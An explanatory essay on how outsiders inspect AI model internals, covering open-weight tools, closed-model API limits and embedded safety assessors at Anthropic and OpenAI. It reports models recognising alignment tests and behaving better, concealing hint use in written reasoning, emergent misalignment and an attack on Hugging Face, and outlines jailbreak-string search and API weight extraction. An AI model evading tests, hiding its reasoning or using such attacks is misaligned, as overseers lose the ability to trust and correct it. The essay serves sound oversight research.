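People without suitable hardware can do some of this work on Neuronpedia, a website Lin created that has over 50 million features and other directions to search. Users can look up a concept by name, enter text to see which features it activates, and steer a model from the browser. The site includes all three collections and SAEs from many other groups. It also lets visitors use Anthropic's Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders on open models. It covers only the models and layers that someone has uploaded, and many of the labels were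 generated automatically, so they need the same testing as any others.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US government-funded service led from Northeastern University, offers more freedom. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a free Python library, which sends NDIF a description of the activations to read or change. NDIF runs it on a model that is already loaded and returns only the results the researcher asked for, such as a logit difference. One person's changes don't affect anyone else's run, so many people can share one copy of the model. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, using NDIF was faster than loading the model on their own machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

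The models available through NDIF include Llama 3.1 405B, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The service is free for research and education, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone in the world can use NNsight itself on their own hardware, and NDIF also has a version that needs no programming.

### What the weights leave out

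Most open-weight models come without their training data. Anthropic could check its explanation of Claude's Russian replies against the training data, but an outsider with only the weights couldn't have done so. Outsiders also lack the text used to train Qwen-Scope's SAEs, because it came from its developer's private data.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that finished models are plentiful but checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, are relatively rare. Developers also keep many of their internal tests private. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they may not know which faults the developer already found or tried to train away.

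A few models are released with much more than their weights. The best known are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that also publishes their training data and many checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the public code used to train the latest version.

With a model like this, someone can trace a feature back to training text by taking one of the Olmo 3 SAEs on Neuronpedia, running training documents through the model and listing those that activate the feature most. They can then search the checkpoints for when the feature's direction first became useful to the model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 Olmo 3 checkpoints from three stages of training, starting with the untrained model.

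The documents that activate a feature aren't necessarily the ones the model learned it from. A Golden Gate Bridge feature would activate on almost every document about the bridge, including thousands that made no difference. The clearest test is to train the model again without the suspected documents, but this takes a great deal of compute. Olmo 3 7B trains at 7,700 tokens a second on each GPU, so every trillion tokens takes about 36,000 GPU-hours.

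Estimating which documents had the most influence takes less compute. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) did this for the confidence that models express in their answers, mainly using OLMo because its data are public. The experiments took about 642 GPU-hours in total. The paper traced models' answers, so its method would have to be adapted to trace an SAE feature.

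Checkpoints can also show the order in which a model learns things, which the finished weights would not show. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 on prompts that either repeated some labels or used each label once. After 21 billion tokens of training, the 1B model could already copy a repeated label. It learned only later to avoid the labels in prompts where none repeated, producing one of them at least 60% of the time at 315 billion tokens but at most 17% of the time from 839 billion onwards.

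Even with OLMo, missing checkpoints can mislead researchers. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that features peaking early in training and then fading were common in Pythia, another open model family, but rare in OLMo-2 7B. However, the OLMo checkpoints began only at step 150. When the researchers left out Pythia's earliest checkpoints, most of the Pythia features that had appeared to fade no longer did.

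### Changes that nobody can recall

Public weights let outsiders check researchers' claims. Without needing anyone's permission, inneratom-ai answered Cammarata's essay with measurements of 23 open models, and other people reran GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen.

Users can also repair a fault that the developer has ignored, though only people who download the repaired version benefit. Likewise, a developer that discovers a serious fault after release can publish a corrected model but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

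The same freedom allows people to remove a model's safety training and share the result. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research doesn't yet offer sufficient safeguards against misuse. Their terms forbid harmful uses, and users who break them can lose their authorisation, but they will still have the files. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that making models more transparent could help people exploit their weaknesses. A service like NDIF has more control than someone who has released a file, because it can stop running a person's experiments.

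Releasing an SAE collection probably adds much less risk than releasing the weights did, since anyone who has the weights can already change the model. Deciding whether to release the weights is harder and depends on the model. Public weights make a small model like Qwen3.5-0.8B much more useful to researchers, and the harm anyone could do with it is limited. The developer of a far more capable model would have to be much surer of its tests before releasing the weights, because it couldn't undo the release.

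### From open models to closed ones

Methods often work on both open and closed models, as the Jacobian lens does, but individual features don't transfer between models. Two models can represent the same property along completely different directions, so a researcher can't take a direction from Qwen and add it to Claude's activations. The researcher has to find the feature again in Claude.

Deng and colleagues found that the value of the Chinese feature rose before the model switched languages in all five models they tested, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A pattern that appears in three companies' models may well appear in a closed model too. Emergent misalignment has already appeared in the closed model GPT-4o and in open models from Qwen and Mistral.

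Measurements are a poorer guide because they can change a lot with a model's size. The repair for unwanted Chinese worked much better at 1.7 billion parameters than at 8 billion, so we have little reason to expect either result in a much larger closed model. Small models may also lack the ability that researchers want to study. In the label experiment, OLMo-2 7B eventually learned to choose the right label even when none repeated, but the 1B model never did. Pythia 1.4B performed at chance on the task at every checkpoint.

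Researchers have often studied weak models even when better ones were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. They did this survey in 2024, before some of today's tools and hosted models existed. Even a larger open model differs from Claude or GPT in its training, and only someone with access to the closed model's activations can check whether a finding about the open model's internals also holds for the closed one.

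## What outsiders can inspect and change in closed models

Usually only a developer's own staff can check a finding against a closed model's activations. Everyone else has less access, and the amount depends on whether they chat with the model, pay for its programming interface (API), test it under contract or work as embedded assessors, who belong to an outside organisation but use the company's offices or systems.

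| | Chat user | Paying developer | Approved researcher | Embedded assessor | Company's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text output | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes before release | Yes, including some unreleased models | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Usually a summary | Usually a summary | In full for some | In full for some | In full |
| Token probabilities | No | Some models | By agreement | By agreement | Yes |
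| Fine-tuning | No | Some models | By agreement | By agreement | Yes |
| Activations | No | No | Not usually | Goodfire, at OpenAI | Yes |
| Steering | No | No | Not usually | No announced right | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | No | No announced right | A restricted group |

An assessor may have more access than anyone has announced, and the last column doesn't apply to every employee. The access developers can buy varies by company and changes often. In 2025, OpenAI and Google offered fine-tuning and token probabilities for some of their models. Anthropic's own API offered neither, although Amazon's cloud service let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. All three companies showed summaries of their newest models' reasoning, and their terms prohibited reverse engineering.

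### What token probabilities give away

Token probabilities are the closest a paying developer gets to a model's internals. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Rome" 10%. The difference between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. A developer can therefore calculate the logit difference, the measure researchers use in activation patching, and see how it changes when they reword the prompt. They can't patch activations, so they don't learn which one caused the change.

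Probabilities can also reveal some of the weights. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector, h, by a matrix W with one row for each token:

logits = Wh

Suppose h has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. Each prompt then gives five logits, but they are always a weighted sum of the same two columns of W. The logits from any third prompt are therefore a combination of those from two suitable prompts. Someone can find the length of h by counting the independent sets of logits.

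In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this to find how many numbers each vector in GPT-3.5 Turbo contains. For under $20, they also recovered all of W for two smaller OpenAI models, apart from an unknown change of axes. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack. W is only the last step of the computation, so the attack didn't reveal how the earlier layers worked, but it explains why a company might hesitate to share even a list of probabilities.

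### Why prompting and fine-tuning are not feature editing

A system prompt that tells a model to be honest changes activations throughout the model, but the developer who writes it can't choose which activations change or see whether a feature for honesty is among them. Fine-tuning through an API changes the model's weights. The developer supplies examples and can use the new model, but the company's software determines which weights change, and the company keeps them. Neither method lets the developer pick a feature, set its strength or check what else changed.

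Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, partly by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's API on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. As outsiders, they could find this important fault using only inputs, outputs and a fine-tuning service, but they couldn't look for its cause inside GPT-4o. OpenAI's own researchers found the toxic persona feature.

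Lack of access to a closed model's internals mainly affects people who want to know why the model behaves as it does. People who only want different answers lose little, since prompting usually works better than steering.

### Asking the model about itself

An outsider can ask a closed model how it reached an answer, but its reply is weak evidence. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. Their attribution graph showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way in the text Claude learned from, and someone without the graph could easily have believed Claude's description.

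Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is more useful, but it can also be incomplete. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic put hints to the answers into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average. Someone who sees only a summary also can't tell whether a missing thought was in the full reasoning.

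Self-reports are sometimes accurate. In another experiment, Lindsey added directions for known concepts to Claude Opus 4.1's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, it named the right concept about 20% of the time. But he could check the reports only because he had added the concepts himself, which an outsider can't do with a closed model.

### Steering open to the public

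The public generally can't use a steered closed model. The best-known exception is Golden Gate Claude, a temporary demonstration in which Anthropic chose the feature and its strength, and users could only see the effect.

Hosted services such as Neuronpedia let users control features directly, but only in open models. In December 2024 Goodfire launched another, called Ember, which let developers search for features in Llama models and turn them up or down. It is unclear whether new users can still sign up. Even if they can, a developer who wants steering in a product is better off planning to run an open model themselves, because a hosted service can close and its features would not carry over to Claude or GPT.

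A closed model's developer could in principle sell customers the same control over features. But a customer who could adjust any feature could weaken the model's refusals, so the developer would have to decide which features were safe to offer. Feature labels are not yet reliable enough to make that easy.

### The case for more than black-box access

Companies sometimes point to outside audits as evidence that their models are safe. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue that an audit's value depends on what the auditors could see. Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers how the company built and uses the model, including its code, data and internal test results.

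White-box access allows stronger attacks. Suppose an auditor is looking for a string of 20 tokens that makes a model answer dangerous requests, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 2 million ways to change a single token of the string. With only the model's answers, the auditor has to try them one by one. With gradients, one backward pass through the model gives an estimate for all 2 million, and the auditor can test just the most promising. (Strings found on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, but if they fail, that is poor evidence that no string would work.)

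White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, which helps them tell whether it lacks a capability or only refuses to use it. A model that refuses to discuss a virus may have learned a lot about it or almost nothing, and a little training to remove the refusals would show which. Auditors can also use interpretability methods that black-box access rules out.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. In the auditing game with a planted motive, for example, the relevant training data helped auditors more than the activations did.

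Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had and which methods they used, because their results are hard to interpret without that information. This is the paper's most practical recommendation, and it requires very little from a company.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, treating it as the minimum any auditor needs. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, and examine the actual system rather than a description of it. White-box access typically doesn't include the training data, and overly broad access can harm a company's competitive position or help people exploit the system.

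The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. But the second also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, and this no longer looks right. Researchers showed by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it did well on Anthropic's alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

### Why developers limit access

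According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. In 2024, OpenAI also gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. A rival could train another model to imitate the full reasoning.

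The risk of theft is the best reason for keeping the weights in-house, since a company cannot recall stolen weights, just as it cannot recall published ones. Transcripts and training data can contain people's conversations and personal details, so privacy is a better reason for restricting access to them.

These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. The risk of theft is a strong reason not to hand over a model's weights, but a much weaker reason not to run an auditor's experiment on the company's own machines. Commercial secrecy is a reason to withhold a number from the public, but not from someone bound by a confidentiality agreement. Companies also have an incentive to limit access because an auditor might find something embarrassing, though they are less likely to give this as a reason.

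### How supervised access could work

One compromise is to let outsiders work on the company's premises or systems. For example, an assessor might suspect that a closed model behaves well only because it recognises tests. They could submit two sets of prompts, one resembling tests and one resembling ordinary work. The company's computers would calculate the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets, subtract that direction while the model runs on the assessor's tests, and repeat this with random directions as a comparison. The assessor would receive only the model's answers, so no weights or activations would leave the company.

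This is roughly how NDIF shares open models, so the engineering isn't the main obstacle. The assessor has to trust that the company ran the experiment as requested. The assessor could check by including a direction with an obvious effect, such as one for French, or by running the code themselves on site.

Until recently, outside testers had much less favorable terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from testers' contracts. OpenAI gave some testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, or the models' full written reasoning. But testers needed written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential.

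METR, a nonprofit evaluator, got better terms early in 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, with full reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. None had the right to approve the final report, but each could redact its own information and could withdraw without public notice until it had approved what the report would disclose about it.

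METR is unusually frank about how needing the companies' goodwill affects its reports. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its main assessment. The absence of criticism in such a report therefore does not imply praise.

The next step was to put assessors inside the companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model comes too late, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company well before release. It also argues that much depends on the company's monitoring rather than on the model. It gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, where the problem arose long before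 the final version.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication.

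The first assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, so it didn't test what METR could do with features. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

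METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

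In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report. The later team had a stronger right to publish, but it also saw far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so more of its evidence was missing from the published version.

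METR had this access and still disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

A committee of the UK Parliament has since asked for the missing evidence. On 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide it because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private. That seems right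 about the commercial argument, though every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, as its first assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of the first three:

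- Apollo Research will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It can use selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample from checkpoints, read transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run.
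- Goodfire will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Only Goodfire's scope mentions model internals, and its work is also the least like an audit. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but it will be little help to an outsider who wants an independent opinion about a feature in GPT.

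Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study OpenAI's internal alignment tests, using a handful of models and their full reasoning. Transluce warns that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

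The assessors can publish, within limits that differ:

| Arrangement | What the company can withhold | What the assessor can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether the findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
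| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The restriction on internal-only models is serious because the most worrying models may be those a company decides not to release. Transluce's full findings will go to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

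According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six has four months for the pilot. The team can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions.

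Contact with staff was also the critics' main complaint. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees know about problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for, so access to them could easily matter more than access to a few more checkpoints.

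OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Its principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about a model's motives.

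These programmes are voluntary, and companies can choose whom they let in. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require a company to give any evaluator access, let alone access to activations. A company could probably comply by reporting that no outsiders took part.

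The Act lets a company redact documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. The company has to describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules cover the company's own documents, so they don't settle disputes like the one over METR's report.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets both the Californian law and the Code.

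The Code's safety and security chapter requires companies whose models pose systemic risks to use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own. Outside evaluators aren't required if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any.

Under the Code, evaluation teams should also have adequate access to the model, which can include activations, gradients, logits and full written reasoning where appropriate, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. This is close to what Casper and colleagues asked for, but "where appropriate" allows a company to argue that its evaluators' methods don't need activations.

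After release, signatories have to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' full reasoning where it exists. They also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the rules on disclosure. This protection helps researchers whose work might otherwise break a ban on reverse engineering, but it doesn't entitle them to the models' activations.

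The European Commission has stronger powers than any private evaluator. When it evaluates a model under the AI Act, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.
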